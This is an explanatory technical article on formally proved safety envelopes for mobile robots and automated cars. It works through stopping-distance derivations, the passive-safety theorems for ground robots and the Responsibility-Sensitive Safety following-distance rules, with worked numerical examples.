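# Formally derived safety envelopes for automated vehicles and mobile robots among people

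## What a safety envelope is and how a worst-case game produces one

A safety envelope is the set of states and actions from which a vehicle or robot can still avoid causing a collision, given stated limits on what everyone else does. A state consists of positions and speeds, and an action is something like braking or steering left. The envelope doesn't determine the route or destination, and a planner may choose any action inside it for comfort, speed or fuel. Engineers derive the envelope from equations of motion and assumptions about other people, then prove that a machine that stays inside it will not cause a collision as long as those assumptions hold.

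The usual alternative to a proof is to measure the accident rate by driving. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted automated cars to be a thousand times safer. They calculated that showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. The three, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, instead proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The other well-developed case, for small ground robots, comes from André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University, which checks its proofs by computer.

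### From a stopping distance to an envelope

Take a robot rolling straight toward a person who stands still. The robot moves at speed v and its brakes take off at least b of speed every second, so it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, and the distance it covers is therefore

v²/(2b).

For illustration, the braking distance from 2 metres per second is 1 metre if the brakes decelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

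A real robot does not brake the instant it should. It reads its sensors, computes, and acts on a cycle, and up to ε seconds may pass before its next decision. This ε is its response time. In the worst case the robot has just started to accelerate at its maximum rate A, so it spends the whole interval gaining speed and then has more speed to lose. The extra distance is

(A/b + 1) · (A·ε²/2 + ε·v).

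With A at 1 metre per second squared and ε at half a second, the robot in the example now needs about 2.7 metres.

Finally, the person may walk toward the robot at any speed up to V. The robot needs ε + (v + A·ε)/b seconds to stop, and in that time the person can cover V·(ε + (v + A·ε)/b) metres. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, this adds about 2.6 metres, bringing the total to 5.3 metres. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) builds its condition for moving obstacles from exactly these terms. The person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped. Whether that counts as a failure by the robot depends on the definition of safety, and the paper proves results for four definitions.

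The long sum applies only to accelerating. To brake at once, the robot needs only v²/(2b) + V·v/b, or 2.5 metres in the example. So a robot that can choose only full acceleration or full braking may accelerate when the person is more than 5.3 metres away, and must brake when the gap is between 2.5 and 5.3 metres. Below 2.5 metres, the robot cannot stop before the person reaches it if the person keeps approaching. These rules form a small safety envelope, with a region of states to stay in and a test for each action.

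### The game

The derivation assumes that the person might move in the worst possible way, but not that the person wants a collision. Platzer (2014), in *Differential Game Logic*, distinguishes true competition, as between two teams of football-playing robots, from "analytic competition", where an analyst assumes interference only to account for the worst case. In his example, the film robot WALL-E is collecting trash when he meets another robot, EVE. He does not know how she is programmed or what her goals are, so the only safe assumption is that she might do anything she is physically capable of.

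That turns the problem into a game played in rounds. The robot picks an action. The opponent then picks how the person moves, within the assumed limits, and how much time passes, up to ε, before the robot may choose again. Modellers let the opponent control the timing because the robot cannot rely on it being favourable, and Platzer describes this as a common device. The rounds repeat as often as the opponent likes, and the robot loses if it ever causes a collision. A winning strategy for the robot is a way of choosing actions that avoids causing a collision whatever the opponent does. The largest possible envelope is the set of states from which the robot has such a strategy.

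Platzer proved that in games of this class, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy from any given state. Therefore, even just outside the largest envelope, the opponent can force a collision without breaking any of the assumed limits.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, show how to get from such a game to a formula that a computer can check. Their first example is a train at position p that must not pass a point e further down the track. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and it makes a decision at least every T seconds. The game has no fixed number of rounds, so nobody can solve it by working through the rounds one at a time. The authors first restrict the train to braking. Braking again and again has the same effect as braking once and holding it, which removes the repetition and leaves an ordinary calculation. The train wins from every state in which

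e − p > v²/(2B).

This is the stopping distance given above. Considering only braking is enough here, because if braking cannot save the train, no other choice can. The second step works backward from this region to find the permissible actions, which are those certain to leave the train inside the region when carried out for one full cycle. Acceleration is therefore permissible when e − p > v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B), while braking needs no test.

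A robot that cannot brake can sometimes stay safe by changing direction. In another of their examples, a robot without brakes moves at constant speed through a corridor with a bend and can only go left or down. If it must commit to one direction forever, it is safe only in the stretch that runs down without end. If it may switch once, most of the other stretch becomes safe too, provided the corridor is wider than the distance the robot covers in one control cycle. A dead end beyond the turn stays unsafe whatever the robot does. The envelope therefore depends on how sophisticated a strategy the analyst lets the robot use, and too simple a strategy excludes states that are in fact safe.

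### Why the opponent needs limits

The walking example depended on the assumed limit V. If V could be arbitrarily large, the term V·v/b could exceed any gap unless v were zero, so the robot could never move. An assumed limit of this kind, such as a top speed, a hardest braking rate or a longest response time, is called a behaviour bound.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. Any of them could swerve or brake into it, and the central car can do nothing to prevent that. It also cannot avoid getting into such a position, since every highway with more than two lanes will produce one. Forbidding the situation, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". In terms of the game, an opponent without limits wins from every state in ordinary traffic.

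They borrow a solution from tort law, where a duty of care requires people to act with reasonable care toward others. A driver who planned for the extreme worst case could not drive, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave. RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers, and its authors argue that regulators should set the values. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the assumptions to contracts that each road user keeps and may plan on others keeping. He also notes how much they implicitly exclude. For example, no following distance in RSS allows for the car in front stopping dead because a comet hit it.

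A second way to make the game winnable is to change what counts as losing. A collision doesn't count as a loss in the robot proofs if the robot was already standing still, or in RSS if it happened because someone else broke the rules. Whenever an author calls an envelope "proved safe", the claim depends on both kinds of concession, and a reader has to ask about each.

### Two logics for stating the claim

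Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with physical motion. Its programs contain ordinary steps such as "set the acceleration to −b", differential equations for the motion that follows, and open choices, such as whether an obstacle slows down. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after all runs of the program α, whatever the open choices, while ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run. Safety is normally an all-runs claim. Mitsch and colleagues also need the other kind when they want the robot to leave a moving obstacle room to stop, because they then have to show that some run exists in which the obstacle stops in time.

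Combining the two gives a short game. In 2012 Quesel and Platzer, in *Playing Hybrid Games with KeYmaera*, considered a robot R in a factory F and the formula [F]⟨R⟩safe, which means that whatever the factory does, the robot has some response that keeps it safe. This formula covers one round, and longer formulas can cover any fixed number of rounds. But differential dynamic logic cannot express in this way that the robot stays safe for however many rounds the factory chooses to play.

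Platzer's differential game logic fills the gap by adding a single operator that swaps the roles of the two players, much as turning a chessboard around does. The players are called Angel and Demon, and papers differ on which one represents the controller. The formula ⟨α⟩φ now means that Angel has a strategy for reaching φ in the game α whatever Demon does, and [α]φ means that Demon has one whatever Angel does. The players' moves can alternate to any depth, and either player can be the one who decides after each round whether to continue.

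Quesel and Platzer had used an earlier and more limited game logic, in which a player must announce the number of rounds at the start. In their example, a robot moves around a factory where two conveyor belts may switch on under it and add to its speed. The robot must never hit the wall, and it must clear one area by a deadline because other machines may then enter. It fails if it always accelerates or always brakes. Using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for such systems, they proved in 2,471 steps that the robot has a strategy for staying within the walls. The proof that includes the deadline took 375,079 steps, and people had to guide 1,673 of them by hand. It covers motion along one axis only.

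Both of the main cases were derived without a game logic. Mitsch and colleagues proved their robot results in differential dynamic logic. They did not need a game because they had already found the test for each action and could then show that every run that respects the tests is safe. RSS is further from a game logic, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated its distances for the worst case and proved by hand that a car that reacts as required will not hit the car ahead. Hasuo wrote in 2022 that the existing proofs of RSS rules were mathematical but "not formalized or mechanized".

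RSS can still be read as a game with a restricted opponent. The car in front may brake, though no harder than its bound, and the ego vehicle, the one whose decisions the rules constrain, reacts after its response time. The ego vehicle has only one strategy, the "proper response", which usually means braking at a set minimum rate. Hasuo describes an RSS rule as this response paired with a condition on present positions and speeds that guarantees the response will work. Some states that fail the condition may be safe for a car with more options. He points to a proposed extension that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which shortens the distance it has to keep.

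### Shields, and what caution costs

An envelope is useful for machine learning because it can be enforced without understanding the controller it constrains. A shield is a checker that lets a learned agent's action through if it stays inside the envelope and replaces it otherwise. Hasuo describes an older arrangement of the same kind, the simplex architecture. A complex controller drives for comfort and progress, a simple one executes only the safe response, and a decision module hands control to the simple one when the safety condition is about to fail. Control can pass back once the condition holds again. The proof concerns the simple controller and the decision module, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

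A shield needs an action to substitute, so Kabra and colleagues require that at least one action pass the envelope's test in every state of the region. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends this requirement to a much wider class of games, including ones where the controller must eventually reach a goal. In those games, a poorly designed envelope can allow every step the controller takes and still leave it with no way to reach the goal. The shield must also be fast. The largest envelope can always be expressed in the game logic, but using it in that form would mean solving a game at every decision, and a simple formula for it may not exist. The 2025 method therefore looks for envelopes that a computer can check quickly, even though some of them will be smaller than the largest one.

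An envelope's permissiveness is how much useful movement it still allows. Envelopes forbid some movements only because the mathematics behind them is more conservative than it needs to be. Mitsch and colleagues, for instance, replace circles around the robot with squares to simplify the arithmetic, which can overstate a distance by a factor of up to √2. Better derivations can allow more movement without reducing safety, and automatic methods exist largely for this purpose.

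The rest comes from the bounds, and no derivation can recover it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade between soundness and usefulness. Assuming that the car ahead can brake very hard makes the model sounder, because real drivers will seldom exceed that limit, but the car behind must keep a longer distance. With no limit, it would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Similarly, if V for the robot in the hallway is raised from 1.5 to 3 metres per second to allow for someone running, the robot needs a gap of 7.9 metres instead of 5.3 before it can accelerate, and it might hardly move in a busy building.

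The proofs assume a value for V, and whether it should be 1.5 or 3 depends on how people behave. If someone exceeds a bound, the theorem no longer applies, but a collision need not follow because the other worst-case assumptions rarely all come true at once. The evidence therefore has to show how often people stay within the bounds and what happens when they do not.

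## Proofs for ground robots: four meanings of "did not cause the collision"

The assumptions a safety proof must make about the people around a robot depend on which collisions count as the robot's fault. A theorem that ruled out every collision, including those with a parked robot, would have to assume severe limits on how people behave. Mitsch and colleagues assume very little about people and instead define fault precisely. They define static, passive, passive friendly and passive orientation safety, and prove for each that a robot obeying a certain test never causes a collision under that definition.

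### From inevitable collisions to passive safety

Passive and passive friendly safety come from earlier work on motion planning. In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) gave that name to any state from which a robot will eventually hit something, whatever it does. LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, two metres from a large wall. Even braking at 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need about 48 metres to stop. At low speeds there are few such states beyond the collisions themselves, but their number grows quickly as speed rises.

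In *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (2009), Maček, Vasquez and colleagues wanted to keep a self-driving car in Zurich out of states that lead inevitably to a collision. Two years earlier, 11 driverless and 50 human-driven cars had shared a course in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race organised by the American military research agency, and competitors had collided at least once. To identify such states with certainty, a car would need complete information about its surroundings and everything that will happen from then on. But its sensors cover only part of the surroundings, and its predictions reach only a limited time ahead. The researchers concluded that nobody can guarantee absolute safety, and settled for two weaker levels of safety that a car can check with the information it has.

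Passive safety, the weaker of the two, guarantees that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. A state is passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre from it stays free of collisions until the robot stands still. This condition does not restrict where the robot stops. Maček and colleagues describe a robot that drives onto a railway track because it can stop there before the train arrives. The move is passively safe, but the train may be unable to stop in time. Passive friendly safety therefore requires the braking manoeuvre to stay free of collisions until the other party would also have had time to stop.

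Their planner checked each of a finite set of braking manoeuvres against the predicted paths of other road users. They reported results only from simulation. Mitsch and colleagues kept the two ideas but dropped the predictions. In their model, a person may move in any direction at any speed up to V, and one proof covers all these motions.

### The control loop

Each round of the model begins with the obstacle, which may be a person, picking a velocity of at most V in any direction. The robot may then always brake at full strength b, or stay where it is if it is already stopped. It may also accelerate at its maximum rate A along a new circular arc, but only if a distance test passes. Both then move for at most ε seconds.

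A person in this model can reverse direction instantly, so the robot must allow for more abrupt movement than any real pedestrian can make. In a further version of the proof, the person may change velocity any number of times between two of the robot's decisions, and the same distance test is still sufficient. The theorem therefore holds even if the robot doesn't notice a change of direction when it happens.

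The robot's options are modelled on the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known 1997 method. A robot using it considers the combinations of forward and turning speed it can reach within a short time, and discards any that would not let it stop before the nearest obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues point out in the 2017 journal version that the original rule for discarding combinations neglects the robot's reaction time. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, that rule allows a speed of 1 metre per second when an obstacle is half a metre ahead. But if the robot may still be accelerating and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, it needs 0.60 metres. The difference is only ten centimetres for a controller this fast, but without it the robot can hit the obstacle.

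The algorithm then chooses the best of the remaining options for reaching the goal. The proof leaves this step out because it establishes that all the remaining options are safe.

### The distance test, term by term

The test for passive safety is the condition derived earlier for a person walking toward the robot. Collected into one formula, it lets the robot accelerate only if its distance to every obstacle is greater than

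v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and decides at least every 0.05 seconds, while people approach at up to 1 metre per second. The first term, the robot's braking distance, is 0.5 metres. The second, the distance a person can cover while the robot brakes, is 1 metre. The last term, for the delay before the robot's next decision, adds 0.20 metres, for a total of about 1.70 metres.

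Static safety applies where nothing else moves. With V at zero, the same formula gives about 0.60 metres. Nearly two thirds of the passive-safety distance is therefore there because of what the person might do. (The preprint's list of passive-safety distances repeats the static ones, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives 1.70 metres for this case.)

### Why one proof covers every value

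Since the number of rounds has no limit, the proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true through every round, and implies safety. For passive safety the invariant is that, whenever the robot is moving, its distance to the obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + V·v/b.

This is the room that the robot needs in order to brake at once, and it comes to 1.5 metres in the worked example.

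The invariant holds at the start because the robot begins at rest, and the invariant places no condition on a robot at rest. It implies safety because a robot with room to brake isn't touching anyone. The remaining step is to show that none of the robot's options can break the invariant.

If the robot brakes for t seconds, it covers v·t − b·t²/2 and the person covers at most V·t. The robot's speed falls by b·t, which shrinks the two terms of the invariant by these same two distances, so if there was enough room before braking, there is still enough afterwards. The case where the robot stands still is trivial. If the robot accelerates for the full ε seconds, it reaches a speed of v + A·ε. The braking room for that speed, plus the distance that the robot and the person may have covered in the meantime, equals the distance in the test. The test therefore checks in advance that the invariant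 will hold when the robot makes its next decision.

None of these steps depends on specific values. The distances cancel in the same way whether the brakes deliver 1 or 8 metres per second squared, as long as b and ε are positive and A and V are not negative. The theorem prover breaks the model into smaller pieces until only inequalities in these symbols remain, and a known procedure can decide whether such inequalities hold for all real numbers. An engineer can therefore fit weaker brakes or assume faster pedestrians without a new proof, although the required distance changes.

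Solving for a curved path would introduce sines and cosines, which that procedure cannot handle. Mitsch and colleagues instead describe the robot's heading by an arrow of length one that turns with the robot, and they never solve for the path. They prove only that after t seconds the robot is still inside a square centered on its starting position, with a half-width equal to the distance it has driven. A straight path is the worst case, so a distance that is safe for it is safe for every curve.

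The square can be far too large for a robot in a tight turn. In one example, a robot drives at 4 metres per second around a circle with a circumference of 2 metres and decides once per second. It goes round twice between decisions and never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it started, yet the basic test reserves 4 metres for that second. An extended theorem uses the obstacle's distance from the circle instead and permits the manoeuvre. Another extension tests the acceleration the robot actually plans to use. In the worked example, a robot that is only going to coast then needs 1.60 metres instead of 1.70, and it no longer has to alternate between full acceleration and full braking.

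For the journal version, Mitsch and colleagues repeated all but one of the proofs in KeYmaera X, which succeeds their earlier prover and has a much smaller core that must be trusted. They also repaired some of the printed statements. For instance, the preprint's starting condition for static safety required the robot to stand still but not to be clear of the obstacle. The repairs did not change the distances. A machine-checked proof covers only the formula entered into the prover, so a reader still has to compare that formula with the one in the article.

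### Leaving other people room to stop

Passive friendly safety also assumes that the other party reacts within τ seconds and can brake at a rate of at least b_o. Someone moving at V covers τ·V before reacting and V²/(2b_o) while stopping, so the robot adds both distances to the passive-safety distance. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, each added distance is 0.5 metres, and the required distance rises from 1.70 to about 2.70 metres.

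For the robot, the proof uses an invariant like the earlier one to show that the additional room is there for as long as the robot moves. For the person, it must show that they have at least one way to stop without touching the robot. An invariant cannot establish that something will eventually happen, so this part of the proof counts down the remaining rounds of braking. If the person can stop within n more rounds, then after one round they can stop within n − 1.

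The two parts use different models of the person. Assuming that the person can change velocity instantly is cautious when the robot has to avoid the collision. When the person has to avoid it, the same assumption makes the claim trivial, because someone who can stop instantly can always avoid hitting a parked robot. The second part therefore limits the person's braking rate. The preprint also let this person turn, but the journal version fixes their direction, on the grounds that a robot at an intersection shouldn't force other cars to change lanes.

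The journal version also changed what the robot guarantees. The preprint's formula required room for the other party at all times, so anyone who walked up to a parked robot would have violated it. The later formula requires that room only while the robot is moving.

This theorem shows that the person can avoid a collision, but a person looking at a phone may not do so. If that person fails to react within τ seconds and walks into the stopped robot, the robot has still satisfied the definition and the person is at fault. The distance is generous in another respect, because it allows for a person who starts to react only after the robot has stopped, although most people would see the robot coming. Maček and colleagues noted that their definition was also conservative, since it used the longest braking time of any moving object in the environment.

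### What the robot cannot see

The passive-safety test requires the robot to know its distance to every obstacle. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) studied robots that see only part of their surroundings. They too settled for passive safety, because absolute safety is impossible in that setting. Maček and colleagues had already suggested handling blind spots cautiously by treating the edge of the visible area as an object that may move in any direction up to some top speed. For a robot without a rear sensor, this is equivalent to always having a person right behind it. Passive safety would then keep the robot from driving at all, even though driving forward would take it away from that person.

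Passive orientation safety divides the responsibility instead. The robot applies the distance test only to obstacles that were visible when it chose its current arc, but it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see at that moment. If its field of view spans an angle of γ radians, an arc of radius r leaves the field after a length of γ·r. The robot's stopping distance, 0.60 metres in the example, must be shorter than this length. At 1 metre per second, a robot that sees the half-circle in front of it may therefore take a turn with a radius of 0.2 metres, while one with a 60-degree view needs a radius of nearly 0.6 metres.

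Under one definition, anyone who comes from outside the robot's field of view and touches it while it is moving is at fault. Mitsch and colleagues intend this definition for structured spaces such as roads with lanes, where no collisions occur if every party takes responsibility for the half-circle ahead. They write that among pedestrians walking freely, stopping for someone close behind may be the right behaviour.

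The stopping condition contains an angle but no range, and it doesn't account for objects that block the view. Someone who steps out from behind a pillar straight ahead was not visible when the robot chose its arc. If the robot hits that person while moving, it still counts as safe under the theorem. In a building with corners and pillars, people would often have to avoid a robot they can't see either.

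The distances below are for the worked example, with everyone moving at up to 1 metre per second.

| Kind of safety | What it assumes about others | Which collisions are not the robot's fault | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | They never move | None | 0.60 m |
| Passive | They move at no more than V | Those in which the robot was at rest | 1.70 m |
| Passive friendly | They also react within τ and can brake at b_o or harder | Those in which the robot was at rest and had left the other party room to stop | 2.70 m |
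| Passive orientation | Those in view move at no more than V, and those out of view keep clear | Those in which the robot was at rest, or the other party came from out of view | 1.70 m to anyone in view, and 0.60 m of path within view |

### Corridors and doorways

Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed at which the robot may still accelerate or choose a new curve at a given distance from the nearest obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues did this for a corridor, where that distance is 1.25 metres, and a doorway, where it is 0.25 metres. With the values used above, the static test allows 1.48 metres per second in the corridor and 0.61 in the doorway. The passive test allows 0.77 metres per second in the corridor and only 0.12 in the doorway.

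Brakes twice as strong raise the doorway speed to 0.26 metres per second. A higher V lowers it. If people may approach at 1.5 metres per second, the doorway speed is 0.06 metres per second, and at about 2.5 metres per second, the pace of a slow jog, the robot is not allowed to set off at all. The same happens in one of the preprint's configurations, where the robot accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared and decides every 0.1 seconds, and people move at up to 2 metres per second. That robot needs 0.42 metres of free space even to start from a standstill.

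Much of this slowness comes from assuming that the door frame can move. If a single V applies to every obstacle, the robot has to allow for the frame approaching at 1 metre per second. Another theorem in the series allows any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed. The frame can then have a limit of zero, and the robot can pass at 0.61 metres per second when nobody is near. But the robot then has to distinguish the frame from a person leaning against it, and if it mistakes a person for part of the wall, it gives that person a limit of zero too. The theorem assumes that these limits are correct. The same applies when an engineer lowers V because only slow-moving people are currently around, which the preprint suggests as a way to make the robot more efficient.

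Labels do not help when the nearby obstacles really are people. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues object that a robot which avoids every inevitable collision state has to stop and wait too often in a crowd. They estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot proceed when it is low enough. Their robot can move through denser crowds, but somebody has to choose and justify the collision risk it accepts.

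### Errors in position, speed and braking

The theorems so far assume that the robot knows its position and speed exactly and that its brakes deliver exactly what the controller orders. Three more theorems relax these assumptions. If the robot's position estimate may be wrong by up to Δp, the required distance grows by Δp. If its speed reading may be wrong by up to Δv, the formula uses the reading plus Δv. If the brakes may deliver only a fraction Δa of their nominal strength, b·Δa replaces b throughout.

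In the worked example, a position error of ten centimetres raises the passive-safety distance from 1.70 to 1.80 metres, and a speed error of 0.1 metres per second raises it to 1.92. Brakes at half strength raise it to 3.30 metres, because the robot takes twice as long to stop and the person keeps walking meanwhile. The worst case here is a robot that accelerates at full strength on a good floor and then has to brake on a slippery one.

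The proof assumes a hard limit on each of these errors and treats every value within it alike, however improbable. Real sensors rarely have hard limits, so Mitsch and colleagues suggest that an engineer may use a statistical range instead, such as two standard deviations around the mean. The guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. They suggest the same for V, which could be the upper end of such a range for obstacle speeds. A robot built this way is safe among people whose speeds match those measured, except for the fastest few per cent.

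### Proofs that the robot gets somewhere

A robot that never moves satisfies all four definitions. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove progress, which requires stronger assumptions about other people than safety does.

They begin with an empty straight lane and a target region in which the robot has to stop. The region must be longer than g·ε + g²/(2b), where g is the robot's approach speed. In the worked example, 15 centimetres are enough for an approach at 0.5 metres per second. The theorem states that the robot can enter the region and never overshoots it. A robot that stays parked forever does not contradict the theorem, which requires only that a way in exists. A second version sets a deadline and removes the robot's option to brake or wait on the way, so every run ends inside the region in time. Starting from rest 5 metres away, the robot needs a deadline of a little over 11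 seconds, most of which it spends covering the 5 metres at its approach speed.

The harder case is an intersection where an obstacle crosses the robot's path. An obstacle that stops at the crossing point and stays there can block the robot forever, whatever the controller does. The model excludes this by giving the obstacle a minimum speed greater than zero. The robot may go ahead if it will pass in front of the obstacle even if the obstacle speeds up, or behind it even if the obstacle moves as slowly as the model allows. Otherwise the robot falls back on the passive-safety rules and waits. The theorem is that the robot has a way to get across.

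When the robot has a deadline, the person's minimum speed determines how long the robot may have to wait. If a person is 10 metres from the crossing point and never moves slower than 0.5 metres per second, the wait can last 20 seconds. A robot standing 2 metres from the point then needs about 2 more seconds to get past it. As the minimum speed approaches zero, the deadline grows without limit.

Pedestrians often stop, which breaks the assumption of a minimum speed. They may halt at the edge of the crossing to let the robot go first, or stop halfway to look at it. Usually this would only delay the robot. But the rule for passing behind a person assumes that the person will have cleared the crossing point before the robot arrives. If the person stops on that point, the robot may already have gone ahead, and a collision is possible. Like V, the minimum speed is a behaviour bound, but a person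 breaks it by being too slow.

### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

A proof about a model does not apply to a machine that differs from it. Mitsch and colleagues address this with ModelPlex, a method that turns a proved model into a monitor, a small program that runs on the robot and compares what happens with what the model allows. The model is unsuitable as a monitor because it contains open choices and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore derives arithmetic conditions that a computer can evaluate in every control cycle, along with a proof that they match the model.

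For passive safety, the monitor checks that the obstacle's measured speed is no more than V and that the robot's latest decision is one of the three that the model permits. If the robot brakes, it must brake at full strength and change nothing else. If it stays put, its speed must be zero. If it drives on, its acceleration must be within the physical limits, its steering must fit its speed, and the distance test must pass. When a check fails, the monitor triggers a safe action such as stopping.

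The monitor can catch a bad decision by the controller before the robot carries it out, and make the robot brake instead. The invariant guarantees that braking will still work. The sensors, however, can detect that a person has exceeded V only after it happens. The robot will then brake, but the distance it kept was calculated for a slower person and may be too short.

In the worked example, the robot drives at 1 metre per second and has just over the 1.5 metres of room that the invariant guarantees. Suppose someone now runs toward it at 3 metres per second, and the robot detects them at once and brakes at full strength. Unless the runner slows down or swerves, they collide after about 0.4 seconds, when the robot is still moving at 0.6 metres per second.

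## Proofs for automated driving: the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules

The robot proofs hold even if a person reverses direction at any instant. At walking pace this requires a metre or so of extra clearance, but on a motorway it would make driving impossible. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared, brakes at 4 and makes a decision every half second. If it applied the passive-safety test to vehicles that can move at 30 metres per second in any direction, it could accelerate only when all of them were more than about 390 metres away. Under RSS, the same car may follow another at about 83 metres. RSS permits the shorter distance because it assumes more about other drivers, chiefly that they keep to their lanes and do not brake harder than a stated rate. Since drivers sometimes break such assumptions, RSS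 also defines who is responsible when a collision follows.

### From the duty of care to five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to express the duty of care in formulas that a computer can check. Some rules of the road are explicit, such as speed limits, and are easy to program. Others are implicit, such as how much distance is safe in the current conditions, and human drivers settle them by common sense. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) groups the implicit rules that RSS formalises under five headings:

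1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The 2017 paper supports its case against proof by miles driven with a short calculation. Suppose a developer needs a system that causes at most one accident in a billion hours, but has built one that causes one in a hundred million. A test of a hundred million hours would contain one accident on average. The chance that it contains none is about 37 per cent, so the developer could easily approve a system that is ten times too dangerous. (The paper proves a looser lower bound, of about 14 per cent.)

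In 2019, Mobileye called statistical arguments a last resort for developers who cannot verify their design formally. With a proved model, testing would only have to show that the software matches the specification. The company has since given statistics a larger role. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a self-driving system to fail no more often than human drivers do. They consider this insufficient because human accident figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they also require developers to eliminate unreasonable risk. The change makes sense because the RSS formulas take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, and a proof about braking cannot show how often a camera misses a pedestrian.

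### The safe following distance

Two cars drive in the same lane. The front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at a_max,brake, the hardest braking that others must expect under the rules. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a_accel during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake until it stops.

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a_accel. Braking from that speed takes at most another (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·a_min,brake). The front car covers v_f²/(2·a_max,brake) before it stops, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The gap between them must therefore be at least

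d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·a_min,brake) − v_f²/(2·a_max,brake).

If the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster, the safe distance is zero.

The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, which is enough as long as a_max,brake is no smaller than a_min,brake. The front car then loses speed at least as fast as the rear car, so once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both are at rest, and the cars cannot touch and then separate again.

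Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a_accel, a_min,brake and a_max,brake are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 15 metres while it responds and 124 metres while it brakes, and the front car covers 56 metres while it brakes, so the safe distance is about 83 metres. The table shows how this distance changes with speed and with the assumption about the front car, when everything else stays the same.

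| Speed of both cars | Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | No more than 8 m/s² | No limit | Two-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 14 m | 16 m | 22 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 35 m | 43 m | 68 m | 40 m |
| 30 m/s | 64 m | 83 m | 139 m | 60 m |

Without a limit on the front car's braking, the rear car must keep its entire stopping distance free, because the front car might stop instantly. Mobileye presents the two-second rule as the human counterpart of the formula. A two-second gap grows in proportion to speed, but braking distances grow with the square of speed. With a limit of 8 metres per second squared, RSS therefore permits a shorter gap than the two-second rule in town, but requires a longer one above about 17 metres per second (63 kilometres per hour).

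The required gap depends just as much on the rear car's own response time and braking rate. If the rear car could respond instantly, it would need 56 metres instead of 83. In the first version of the paper, both cars brake at the same maximum rate, which at 8 metres per second squared would allow a gap of only 21 metres. Later versions use separate rates, so the rear car keeps more distance and has to brake only moderately.

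The limit of 8 metres per second squared on the front car's braking is a convention, since many cars can brake harder. Hasuo suggests that such limits may have to differ between countries, driving cultures and types of road. They might also depend on signals, since a driver who sees a blinking indicator has different duties from one who does not.

### Braking or steering back

A gap shorter than d does not matter if the other car is in the next lane. RSS therefore measures distance along the lane and across it separately, and treats a curved lane as if it were straight.

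The lateral distance, measured across the lane, is also based on a worst case: both cars accelerate sideways toward each other during the response time, then brake until their sideways movement stops. The distance is safe if the cars are still separated by at least μ, a small margin that allows for the slight weaving of ordinary driving. If sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 metres per second squared, sideways braking is at least 0.8, and the response time is half a second, two cars driving straight need about 6 centimetres between them, plus μ. If one is drifting toward the other at half a metre per second, they need about 53 centimetres, plus μ.

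A situation is dangerous only when both the longitudinal and lateral distances are unsafe. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this definition. The danger threshold is the moment the situation becomes dangerous. Each car then has ρ seconds to begin its proper response, which depends on which distance was still safe just before the threshold.

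Only lateral distance separates cars driving side by side. If one drifts over, that distance becomes unsafe, and the proper response is to stop moving sideways. A car already driving straight need not respond. When one car follows another in the same lane, only longitudinal distance separates them. Once it becomes too short, the rear car must brake at a_min,brake or harder, while the front car may keep driving or brake, up to its limit. If two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, both must brake. At 10 metres per second, each needs 22 metres to respond and stop, so the situation becomes dangerous when they are 44 metres apart.

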